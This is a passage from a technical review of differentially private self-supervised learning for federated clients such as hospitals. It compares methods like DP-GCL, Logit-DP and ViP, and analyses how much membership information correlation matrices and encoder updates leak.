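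The stated values of ε may be too low. The algorithm adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $C$ is the clipping length, and Huang and colleagues use a standard accounting tool that takes the ratio of noise to sensitivity as input. If they entered σ, they treated the sensitivity as $C$, but one record can change a clipped batch gradient by up to $2C$. The true ε would then be more than twice the stated one. The correction would hardly alter the conclusions, because accuracy changes very slowly with ε in these tests.

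### Clipping the gradients of similarities

Logit-DP, the method of Kong and colleagues, clips at an earlier point in the calculation. The InfoNCE gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the pairwise similarities $s_{ij}$:

$$\nabla L = \sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,\nabla s_{ij}, \qquad w_{ii} = p_{ii}-1, \quad w_{ij} = p_{ij}\ \text{for } j\neq i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of record $j$ in the denominator of record $i$'s loss, and the temperature is 1. If the positive has a share of 0.4 and two negatives have 0.35 and 0.25, the weights are −0.6, 0.35 and 0.25. Logit-DP clips every $\nabla s_{ij}$ to length at most $C$ before applying the weights. The absolute values of one record's weights add up to less than 2, so the signal can grow with the batch while the sensitivity stays bounded.

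This takes a lot of computation, because a batch of 1,000 records has a million similarities. When Li and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR-10, it took 60 hours, compared with 48 minutes for whole-batch clipping.

Kong and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5 and classified each test image by its three nearest neighbours. They compared Logit-DP with whole-batch clipping and with training without noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent. Random guessing would score 10%.

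| Encoder | Without noise | Logit-DP | Whole-batch clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 21.2 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| ResNet18 | 27.8 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

The paper's main text reports these results as fractions of the accuracy without noise, such as 0.73 for Logit-DP with ResNet18, and concludes that private training comes close to ordinary training. However, the absolute accuracy of all the encoders was poor, and on the small network Logit-DP did no better than the simpler method.

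Kong and colleagues also froze the small encoder and trained a classifier on top of it, without noise, to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories. Accuracy was 16.9% with the Logit-DP encoder and 16.7% with the encoder trained without noise. Noise is unlikely to have improved the encoder, so a single run of this test probably can't distinguish between the two encoders.

### Comparing and clipping within small groups

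DP-GCL (Li et al., 2026) randomly divides each batch into groups of about 16 records, compares records only within each group, and clips each group's gradient. Changing one record affects only one group's gradient, so the sensitivity is $2C$ regardless of the number of groups. With 128 groups, the summed gradient can have a norm of up to $128C$, compared with $C$ under whole-batch clipping.

The method needs both to compare records within groups and to clip by group. If it compared records across the whole batch but clipped by group, one record could change all 128 gradients. If it compared records within groups but clipped the total, the signal would again be limited to $C$. In an ablation on four image–text datasets, Li and colleagues found that either part alone helped little or lowered accuracy.

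Smaller groups give a stronger signal but fewer negatives. Without noise, accuracy generally rose with group size and levelled off at around 128 to 256 records. With noise, groups of about 4 to 16 worked best. The method adds altered copies of the other records in the group to replace some of the missing negatives, which improves accuracy modestly without weakening the privacy guarantee. The assignment to groups must not depend on the records. Grouping similar images would give harder and more useful negatives, but adding one image could then move others into different groups and break the guarantee.

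Li and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a randomly initialised ResNet18, 45,000 training images and 1,200 steps. They also included DP-SGD with InfoNCE, which clips each record's gradient. The table gives linear-probe accuracies in per cent.

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| Logit-DP | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| DP-SGD | 32.0 | 33.6 |
| DP-CLIP | 33.4 | 35.1 |
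| DP-GCL | 37.6 | 42.3 |
| Training without noise | 60.3 | 60.3 |

At ε = 10, DP-GCL gains 11.7 points over the untrained network, or 39% of the 29.7 points that training gains without noise. DP-CLIP gains 15% of those 29.7 points, and Logit-DP gains 5%. Small gains may not reflect learning. DP-SGD scored three points above the untrained network, but if its noise was scaled to its full sensitivity, its updates were almost pure noise.

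Even 60.3% is low for CIFAR-10. Jing and colleagues reached 90.2% with pooled training without noise, though they trained for much longer. The gap between DP-GCL and a fully trained encoder is therefore probably larger than 18 points. The linear probe is also trained without noise, on labelled images. If those images and labels are private, the classifier needs separate protection.

DP-GCL came closer to training without noise on larger datasets:

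| Data at ε = 10 | Training images | Untrained | DP-GCL | Without noise | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs (EuroSAT) | 21,000 | 50.5% | 59.1% | 88.4% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45,000 | 30.6% | 42.3% | 60.3% | 39% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 55,000 | 76.0% | 82.9% | 92.6% | 42% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon) | 269,538 | 69.7% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 63% |

The datasets differ in difficulty as well as size, but the trend is consistent with the noise multipliers, which fell from 2.0 for the smallest dataset to 0.59 for the largest. The tissue result is encouraging for medical images, but the encoder was trained on over 50 times as many images as a hospital with 5,000 scans has.

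More data helps less when it differs from the images in the final task. Li and colleagues also trained DP-GCL on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and tested the encoder on CIFAR-10. At ε = 10, it reached 40.2% accuracy, slightly below the encoder trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### Retrieval and a membership test

The differences were larger when Li and colleagues trained image and text encoders to match images with their descriptions. They fine-tuned CLIP with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table shows, for ε = 10, how often the correct description was among the ten closest to an image.

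| Data | Before private training | DP-CLIP | DP-GCL | Training without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (PEDES) | 15.5% | 18.5% | 65.9% | 87.9% |
| Pedestrians (RSTPReid) | 15.3% | 17.2% | 38.0% | 53.3% |
| Clothing | 3.5% | 3.6% | 26.3% | 51.9% |
| Radiology images | 20.5% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 58.3% |

The DP-CLIP figures are the best test results reached at any point in training, because the older methods were unstable. Their accuracy in the reverse task, finding an image from its description, eventually fell almost to zero.

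DP-CLIP did much better in its own paper, even though both studies started from CLIP. The tasks differed, and choosing among ten class names requires less precise representations than finding one person's description among thousands. Public pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that whole-batch clipping will work.

Li and colleagues also ran a membership attack based on the training loss, with full access to the weights of the retrieval encoders. Without noise, the attack detected 10.4% to 65.2% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would detect 1%. At ε = 10, it detected at most 2.6%, which is far below what the guarantee allows. Stronger attacks, such as comparing several views or training reference models, might detect more.

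### Why the results for Logit-DP disagree

Kong and colleagues found that Logit-DP's accuracy was close to that of training without noise, whereas Li and colleagues found it was close to that of an untrained network. Both studies trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy using three nearest neighbours, so their absolute results can be compared directly.

| | Kong and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
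|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 10 |
| Training steps | About 100 | 1,200 |
| Untrained network | – | 24.5% |
| Logit-DP | 20.2% | 25.3% |
| Whole-batch clipping | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Training without noise | 27.8% | 59.4% |

The two studies conflict mostly because Kong and colleagues compared against a weak baseline. They trained the ResNet18 for two passes through the data, and without noise it scored only three points higher than the later study's untrained network. An encoder trained with noise could therefore come close to that score after learning very little. The privacy budget can't explain the difference, since the later study allowed a larger ε and still found almost no improvement.

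Kong and colleagues ran Logit-DP for 100 epochs to check that its advantage wasn't just due to stopping early. They report the training loss for that run, which doesn't measure how useful the representations became.

The two studies still disagree on whether Logit-DP beats whole-batch clipping. One possible reason is the temperature. The sensitivity bound for Logit-DP at temperature τ and batch size $n$ is

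$$\frac{2C}{\tau}\left(1+\frac{(n-2)\,e^{2/\tau}}{e^{2/\tau}+n-1}\right)$$

which follows from the published proof if one divides the similarities by τ. With τ = 1 and batches of 1,000, the longest possible signal is 120 times the sensitivity. With τ = 0.5 and batches of 2,048, as in the later study, it is only 38 times. For retrieval, Li and colleagues used τ = 0.01, and the ratio falls to about 1. This would explain why Logit-DP was no use there, assuming that they scaled the noise to this bound.

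Tuning may matter too. Kong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and clipping length for each method, while Li and colleagues used the same settings for all of them. A clipping length that suits the gradient of a group may be far too large for the gradient of one similarity, and Logit-DP would then add more noise than it needs. The ranking of the older methods is therefore uncertain. DP-GCL's lead is more convincing because it beat them all on each of the eight datasets.

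### Masked reconstruction on very large data

Yu and colleagues first trained ViP, a masked autoencoder, without noise on about a million computer-generated textures, which contain no private information. They then trained it with ordinary DP-SGD at ε = 8 on 233 million images from the web. The next table gives linear-probe accuracies in per cent on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals.

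| Encoder | Private training data | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures only | None | 49.8 | 32.4 |
| ViP | 2 million images | 52.6 | 37.0 |
| ViP | 23 million images | 53.7 | 37.6 |
| ViP | 233 million images | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| SimCLR, without noise | – | 67.5 | 34.8 |

ViP has the strongest result for an encoder trained privately without labels or public photographs. Its accuracy was 11.8 points lower than SimCLR's on ImageNet, but SimCLR had trained on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, which neither model had trained on, ViP was 3.3 points ahead. The two models differ in data, architecture and training method, so neither gap measures the effect of the noise added for privacy.

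Most of the accuracy came from training on the textures. Private training on 233 million photographs added only 5.9 points on ImageNet. When Yu and colleagues then trained the whole network on labelled ImageNet images, also at ε = 8, accuracy was 50.3% starting from ViP and 48.9% starting from the encoder trained only on textures. A client could generate such textures itself and get much of this benefit without exposing any records.

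Accuracy depended heavily on batch size. ViP used batches of 98,304 images. With batches of 8,192 and the same total computation, private training lowered ImageNet accuracy to 43.9%, from 49.8% without the photographs. The smaller batches needed slightly less noise per step, but the gradient signal in each step was up to 12 times smaller. A hospital with 5,000 scans can't form even a batch of 8,192 on its own. Ten such hospitals could if they added up their gradients at every step, but that would take thousands of rounds and secure aggregation.

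Larger networks did better in private training, even though noise grows with the number of weights. The improvement was much smaller when training started from random weights instead of weights learned from textures. Good initial weights may matter more than keeping the network small, at least with this much data.

In Wang and colleagues' much smaller experiments, accuracy fell sharply at the same ε, which shows that a decomposable loss doesn't make up for a lack of data.

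### Keeping a public encoder fixed

A client can avoid noisy encoder updates by not training the encoder. Asadian, Weidner and Jiang (2022), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Differentially Private Learning*, trained encoders with SimCLR on unlabelled public images and froze them. They trained only a small classifier on the private images and labels. For ten classes and 512-dimensional representations, a linear classifier has 5,130 weights. At the same noise level, the noise vector for this classifier is about 46 times shorter than that for a whole ResNet18.

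The accuracies on CIFAR-10 were high even with strong privacy:

| Public images for the encoder | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, whole network trained privately | 3 | 59.2% |
| One photograph | 3 | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, without labels | 1.5 | 78.2% |
| ImageNet, without labels | 2 | 94.9% |

The encoder in the second row learned from many altered crops of a single photograph, yet its accuracy was 24 points higher than DP-GCL's at ε = 10, and the classifier was private as well. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ and Asadian and colleagues replaced some learned filters with combinations of fixed ones. But it suggests that private contrastive training on 45,000 images produces worse features than training on almost any public source of images.

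At ε = 2, features learned from unlabelled public images were 0.5 to 8.6 points better than features learned from labelled ones on datasets of crops, satellite photographs and skin lesions. Further training with the public labels made the features worse for these tasks, probably because it discarded details that weren't needed to tell the public classes apart.

The purpose of federated self-supervised learning is to learn from the clients' unlabelled records, which a fixed encoder cannot do. A fixed encoder is a good choice for photographs of everyday objects, for which public data is plentiful. Private encoder training is easier to justify for unusual scans or sensor data, but a client is also likely to have few records of these kinds.

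Between these extremes, a client can train a small part of the encoder, as DP-GCL did with LoRA for its retrieval models. Training the added matrices for only the value projections in each attention layer gave 64.5% on the larger pedestrian dataset, compared with 65.9% for the standard choice of two projection types, so most of the benefit came from a small number of private weights.

### Federated training with private encoders

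In federated experiments from 2026, researchers protected encoder updates but trained with other losses. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Autoencoder for ECG Anomaly Detection on Edge Devices*, Akyol, Szeląg and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct normal heart recordings, so that a large reconstruction error signals an abnormality. They divided 6,294 recordings among ten simulated hospitals, which received between 27 and 2,045 each. The hospitals trained for 50 rounds of five local epochs and added noise with DP-SGD before sending their updates.

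The protected unit is one recording. The full dataset has 21,799 recordings from 18,885 patients, so protecting recordings comes close to protecting patients. Akyol and colleagues recommend ε = 4, with δ = 0.00001, for each hospital over the whole training run. They measure detection of abnormal recordings by AUROC, the probability that the network scores an abnormal recording higher than a normal one (0.5 is chance). Federated training without noise reached an AUROC of 0.782. They found that learning broke down below about 0.61, so any setting that stays above this AUROC loses at most about 0.17.

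The smallest hospital needs much more noise to reach the guarantee. It has 27 recordings, so every batch contains all its data, and 250 steps at ε = 4 require a noise multiplier of about 17. The hospital with 2,045 recordings uses batches of 64 and needs a multiplier of only about 3, although it takes 32 times as many steps. Relative to the largest possible signal, the small hospital's noise is 13 times larger. Weighting updates by hospital size limits the effect of this noise, because the small hospital's update makes up only 0.4% of the shared model, but its patients also contribute almost nothing to what the model learns.

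*Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (Luque, López and Sant, 2026) protects whole clients in a speech-to-text system that joins a speech encoder to a language model. Clients train small matrices added to both, using transcripts as labels. Each of the 316 clients held one speaker's recordings, and about 94 clients took part in each of the 40 rounds.

When the whole update is clipped to a single length $C$, the language model's changes, which are about ten times larger per matrix, determine how much the encoder's changes shrink. The encoder's changes then become too small to distinguish from the noise. Luque and colleagues clip the two parts separately, to lengths $C\sqrt{\alpha}$ for the encoder and $C\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ for the rest. The squares of these lengths add up to $C^2$, so the sensitivity and the overall ε stay the same. With α = 0.05, the ratio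 of noise to clipping length is 4.5 times as high for the encoder as it would be with a single length $C$, but only 2.6% higher for the language model.

This approach reached about the same word error rate as private training with a single clipping length, while methods that divided one budget among all the layers did much worse or failed to train. This approach might also help self-supervised clients that upload an encoder and a projector whose updates differ greatly in size.

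However, the formal guarantee is very weak. The noise multiplier was 0.1, which gives ε of about 90 at δ = 0.00001 for a single round in which a speaker takes part. Even for the encoder alone, where the relative noise is larger, ε is about 12 for one such round. The small loss in accuracy is therefore little evidence of how much strong protection would reduce accuracy.

If clients instead share clipped class statistics, as in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*, the amount of noise they need doesn't depend on the number of weights in an encoder.

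Neither the heart-recording system nor the speech system trains a contrastive encoder, and no published experiment seems to have trained one in a federation with a per-record privacy guarantee for the updates. DP-GCL would be a natural method to try because its privacy proof covers the whole sequence of noisy updates. A hospital could therefore run it locally and send the result to a server it doesn't trust.

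In DP-GCL's CIFAR-10 run at ε = 10, which reached 42.3% accuracy, the noise in each step was at least 59 times as large as the signal. A hospital with 5,000 scans, batches of 512 and groups of 16 has only 32 groups per step. By a rough calculation, its noise-to-signal ratio would be about 390 for the same ε and number of steps. Averaging the gradients of ten such hospitals would reduce the ratio to about 125 if the gradients agreed. That is still about twice the ratio in the CIFAR-10 run, even though the hospitals together have slightly more images than that run used. At ε = 3 and with the 10,000 local steps of Jing and colleagues' training schedule, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2,900 for each hospital.

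## How the two sources of leakage compare in size

Jing and colleagues describe the leakage from their noisy correlation matrices as "typically insignificant when compared to the leakage resulting from the encoders", but they don't measure this. The accompanying tables report accuracy at different values of ε, and ε limits only the leakage from the matrices. They give no figure for leakage from the encoder and don't test attacks on either source. The claim is plausible for hospitals with thousands of scans, but which source leaks more depends on the client and on how one measures leakage.

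### Counting the numbers sent

A symmetric 512 × 512 matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. A ResNet18 encoder has about 11 million weights, roughly 85 times as many. The difference can be much smaller, since a standard ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights. Jing and colleagues used a modified ResNet20 on two of their three datasets.

The number of values a hospital sends is a poor measure of leakage. A million zeros would reveal nothing, but someone who knows about all the other patients could use the exact patient count, a single number, to work out whether one particular person is a patient.

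Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, work out how the number of entries affects leakage from an exact average. Their attacker knows the distribution that the records come from and must decide whether a record $z$ is one of the $n$ records in the average. If the $d$ entries are independent, the success of the best attack depends on the score

$$m = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

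where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of entry $j$ in the population. The attacker has to tell apart two normal distributions that lie $\kappa = \sqrt m$ standard deviations apart. For a typical record, $m$ is about $d/n$, and for an outlier it is larger.

For the average of 5,000 representations with 512 entries each, $d/n$ is 0.1, and the attack detects 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. For the 131,328 distinct entries of the correlation matrix, $d/n$ is 26, and the attack detects 99.7% of members at the same rate of false positives. The 99.7% figure is only a rough estimate because the entries of the matrix aren't independent.

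Azize and Basu point out that the same analysis applies to DP-SGD, because each step releases a noisy average of clipped gradients. Without noise, the average gradient of a ResNet18 over 5,000 records would have a score above 2,000 if its entries were independent, which they aren't. In theory, attacks on the matrix and on the gradient would both almost certainly succeed, so the encoder's larger number of weights doesn't show that it leaks more.

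Noise can greatly reduce leakage without changing the number of entries. With enough noise for ε = 3 at δ = 0.01, κ for the matrices falls from 5.1 to at most 0.87. That limit holds even for an attacker who knows every other record and sees every matrix the client releases.

### Comparing formal guarantees

In the published FedSC runs, the matrices have ε between 3 and 12, while the unprotected encoder updates have no finite ε. A release with no finite ε can still leak very little, so this difference doesn't show that the updates leak more. For example, if a hospital publishes the average age of its 5,000 patients, rounded to the nearest ten years, one patient's age would almost never change the result. The release still has no finite ε, because some pairs of neighbouring datasets fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

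The guarantee for the matrices is also only an upper limit. The next table shows how well the best possible attack could do if the noise barely met each ε at δ = 0.01 and the attacker knew every record except the target.

| ε for the matrices | κ | Highest accuracy on a balanced test | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 67% | 7% |
| 6 | 1.57 | 78% | 22% |
| 12 | 2.73 | 91% | 66% |

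The limit at ε = 12 is about as high as the accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured on deliberately overfitted encoders. Their attacker knew far less, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a guarantee of ε = 12 is too weak to show that the leakage from the matrices is insignificant. That claim is more credible at ε = 3.

Huh, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Feature Reconstruction Aided Federated Learning*, prove that clients get a stronger guarantee by sending features than by sending gradients of the same total size. Their clients train an autoencoder to transmit images. Clients with good connections send the largest changes in their weights, and clients with poor connections send features of public images. Both kinds of client first add Laplace noise to their weight changes. For each round, the proof gives

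$$\varepsilon_{\text{gradients}} = \frac{2SG}{N}\Big(\frac{2}{\sigma_1}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2}\Big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{features}} = \tfrac12\,\varepsilon_{\text{gradients}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $S$ is the number of values a client may send, and $G$ is the limit on the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The noise scale is $\sigma_1$ for choosing which changes to send and $\sigma_2$ for the values sent.

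The factor of two arises because only the encoder produces features, and Huh and colleagues assume that the encoder has half of the weights and accounts for half of $G$. A client that sends features therefore has half as much to protect. The proof also assumes that the $S$ selected changes make up a share $S/N$ of the total. Because these are the largest changes, their share is at least $S/N$, and the true ε could be higher for both kinds of client.

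This result doesn't show that correlation matrices leak less than encoder updates. In Huh and colleagues' method, the features need no added noise of their own because they come from public images and an encoder that is already noisy. A FedSC client computes its matrix from private records, so noise in the encoder wouldn't protect the matrix. The client also uploads its encoder.

### Attacks on shared matrices

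No published study seems to have attacked the correlation matrices of a self-supervised encoder. The closest evidence comes from *FPLIER* (Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues, 2026), which finds groups of genes that vary together across samples from several institutions. The clients use secure aggregation to sum matrices of products between gene measurements. These matrices resemble correlation matrices, but they are computed directly from the data instead of from an encoder's representations.

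Malpetti and colleagues tested whether the server could tell the clients' training samples from samples the clients had held out. They used the span test described earlier, which measures how much of a candidate sample lies outside the span of the training data. They also attacked the finished model by checking how closely it could reconstruct each of the same candidates. They varied the number of training samples by adding public data.

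With fewer samples than genes, the matrix attack had an AUROC close to 1, where 0.5 is chance. The model attack was less successful but still well above chance. Once there were more samples than genes, the matrix attack quickly fell to about chance, while the model attack declined more gradually. For two clients, the model attack hardly declined. The matrix therefore leaked more than the model when there were few samples, which is the reverse of FedSC's ranking. However, the clients added no noise, and the model was a linear factorisation, not a neural network.

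In FedSC's experiments, clients had 5 to 20 times as many records as the representation had dimensions, so this attack would fail on the clients' matrices even without noise. It could still work on the matrix from a phone with 100 photographs.

Matrices from larger datasets may still reveal membership, even though the attack fails on them. An attacker could calculate $z^\top R^{-1}z/n$, which measures how unusual a candidate's representation $z$ is for the client whose matrix is $R$. Including a record in the client's data lowers that record's score. For 5,000 normally distributed representations with 512 dimensions, a typical member would score about 0.102 and an equally unusual non-member about 0.114, with a spread of only about 0.002.

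This gap is about five standard deviations, close to the rough estimate from $d/n$. To use it, the attacker needs to know how unusual the candidate is in the general population. Real representations aren't normally distributed, and the attacker doesn't know which random views the client used, so a real attack would be less accurate. But the calculation suggests that even a client with 5,000 records needs noise.

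Matrices from very small datasets can reveal whole records. In *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo (2026) give the example of a clinic that records whether each of its three patients tested positive, is male and used drive-through testing. The clinic shares the sum of the outer products of the patients' records, a 3 × 3 matrix with 1, 1 and 0 on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

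The diagonal shows that one patient tested positive, one was male and none used the drive-through. The zero in the first row and second column shows that the male patient was not the one who tested positive. Together, these entries determine all three records, except for their order.

In simulations with 2 to 20 patients and 3 to 10 binary entries, Hanada and colleagues often recovered every record from a matrix without noise, especially when there were few patients. Moderate noise almost eliminated full recovery, even at formal guarantees as weak as ε = 48. Representations are harder to recover because their entries aren't limited to two values.

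*HFedATM* (2025) and *DeepAFL* share such matrices and argue that the server can't recover a client's data from them, because many different datasets produce the same matrix. *DeepAFL* adds that the server doesn't know how many records there are. Neither argument rules out membership inference. The gene matrices have the same ambiguity, and Malpetti and colleagues' attack on them didn't use the number of samples.

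### What a matrix adds to the weights

A client in FedSC sends its encoder anyway, so the leakage from the matrix is whatever an observer learns from it beyond what the encoder reveals. For a linear encoder with weights $W$, the matrix is $R = WCW^\top$, where $C$ is the correlation matrix of the client's inputs. A server that already has $W$ learns from $R$ how the client's data vary in the directions that the encoder preserves. The encoder update also depends on $C$, but less directly than $R$ does.

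Jing and colleagues' view that a shared predictor leaks about as much as the matrix rests on work by Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*. For a simplified version of BYOL with a linear encoder and a linear predictor $P$, Tian and colleagues prove that

$$\|RP-PR\|_F \le e^{-2\lambda t}\,\|R_0P_0-P_0R_0\|_F$$

where $t$ is training time, λ is a positive constant and the subscript 0 marks the starting values. As the left side approaches zero, the predictor and the correlation matrix come to share the same eigenvectors. The proof assumes that the predictor is symmetric and that the data vary equally in all directions. It also requires the slowly changing copy of the encoder to stay proportional to the encoder itself. The same alignment appeared when Tian and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on photographs without forcing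 the predictor to be symmetric.

In the simplified model, weight decay also makes each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix $R$ proportional to the square of the predictor's corresponding eigenvalue. A server could therefore estimate $R$, up to scale, by squaring the predictor. Tian and colleagues calculated the predictor from $R$ instead of training it. This gave 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

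These results suggest that a linear predictor and the matrix reveal much the same information about a client's data as a whole, but they are much weaker evidence about single records. If representations have length one, replacing one record among 5,000 changes the matrix by at most 0.0003. A predictor could match the matrix's main directions well without preserving a difference that small. The proof also doesn't cover the three-layer predictor that Jing and colleagues describe as typical. FedU sends its predictor without noise, so the predictor could reveal more about a single record than a noisy matrix does.

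The matrices also add less leakage if the encoder has already revealed a lot. Suppose an attack on the updates has roughly normal scores and its errors are independent of the noise in the matrices. If the attack is 91% accurate, matrices with ε = 3 and δ = 0.01 could raise its accuracy to at most 92%. If it is only 60% accurate, as most of Chen and colleagues' attacks were after 100 rounds, the matrices could raise its accuracy to 69%. FedSC's claim is therefore most plausible for encoders that have memorised a lot. Shorter training would make the matrices a larger part of the total leakage.

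### Splitting a privacy budget

If clients also protect their encoder updates, they decide how much the matrices and the updates may each leak. For example, a hospital with 5,000 scans that wants ε = 3 at δ = 0.00001 for everything it sends can have a total κ of 0.72. The values of κ² for the matrices and the updates must then add up to 0.72², or 0.52.

The next table assumes 200 matrices, 10,000 gradient steps, representations of length one and the decomposable version of the spectral loss. The matrix noise is for the average over ten such hospitals, and the signal in that average has norm at most 1.

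| Share of κ² for the matrices | ε of the matrices alone | ε of the updates alone | Norm of noise in the average matrix | Noise multiplier for gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 14.6 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 15.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 20 |

In the 20% row, the two values of ε add up to 3.8, but the releases together satisfy ε = 3 because simple addition overstates the combined privacy loss.

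An equal split gives the matrices and the updates the same limit on leakage, however many numbers each contains. If the hospital instead gave each its own guarantee of ε = 3, the total ε would be about 4.5, and the matrices would account for half of κ².

Giving the matrices a small share of the privacy budget adds little noise to the gradients, but may make the matrices too noisy to be useful. The hospital could reduce the noise in each matrix by sending fewer of them. If it sent 50 instead of 200, the noise in each would be half as large for the same share. The best split depends on how much the matrices improve the encoder's accuracy at each noise level, which no experiment has measured with protected updates.

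### Testing both leaks on the same records

To determine which leak is larger, researchers would need to attack the matrices and the updates with the same method and the same records. Malpetti and colleagues' experiment is a useful template, although they used different scores for the matrix and the finished model.

A first test could simulate one client for a single round. Researchers would set aside 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and train a starting encoder on the other 50,000. In each run, the client would draw 5,000 of the 10,000 images at random, compute its correlation matrix, train for five epochs and upload the matrix and the new weights. Each image would be a member in about half of the 200 runs. The client's training would total 1,000 epochs, as many as one client completes in a full FedSC run.

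The researchers would then compare an attacker who sees only the matrix, one who sees only the update and one who sees both. All three need the starting encoder, since without it they couldn't compare an image's representation with the matrix. For each image, the attackers would use half the runs to learn how their scores differ when the image is included, and the other half to test their guesses. The attacker who sees both releases would combine the two scores. The leakage that the matrix adds is how much better this attacker does than the one who sees only the update.

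The 100 test runs would give about 500,000 guesses about non-members, enough to measure detection at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers should repeat the test with clients that hold 100 and 1,000 images, with and without noise in the matrices, and with protected updates. When only one matrix is released, they should set its noise so that this release alone has the same ε as a full training run, because the test would otherwise understate the leak.

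A weak attack could make either leak look small. For a noisy matrix, researchers can calculate how well the best possible attack would do and compare their result with that. They have no such limit for unprotected updates, so they should try several scores, including the similarity of views, the length of the representation and how well the update matches the candidate's own gradient.

The ranking could also change over a full training run. As the client sends more matrices, an attacker can average out some of their noise, while the encoder may memorise more with each round. After the single-round test, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with several clients over all 200 rounds.
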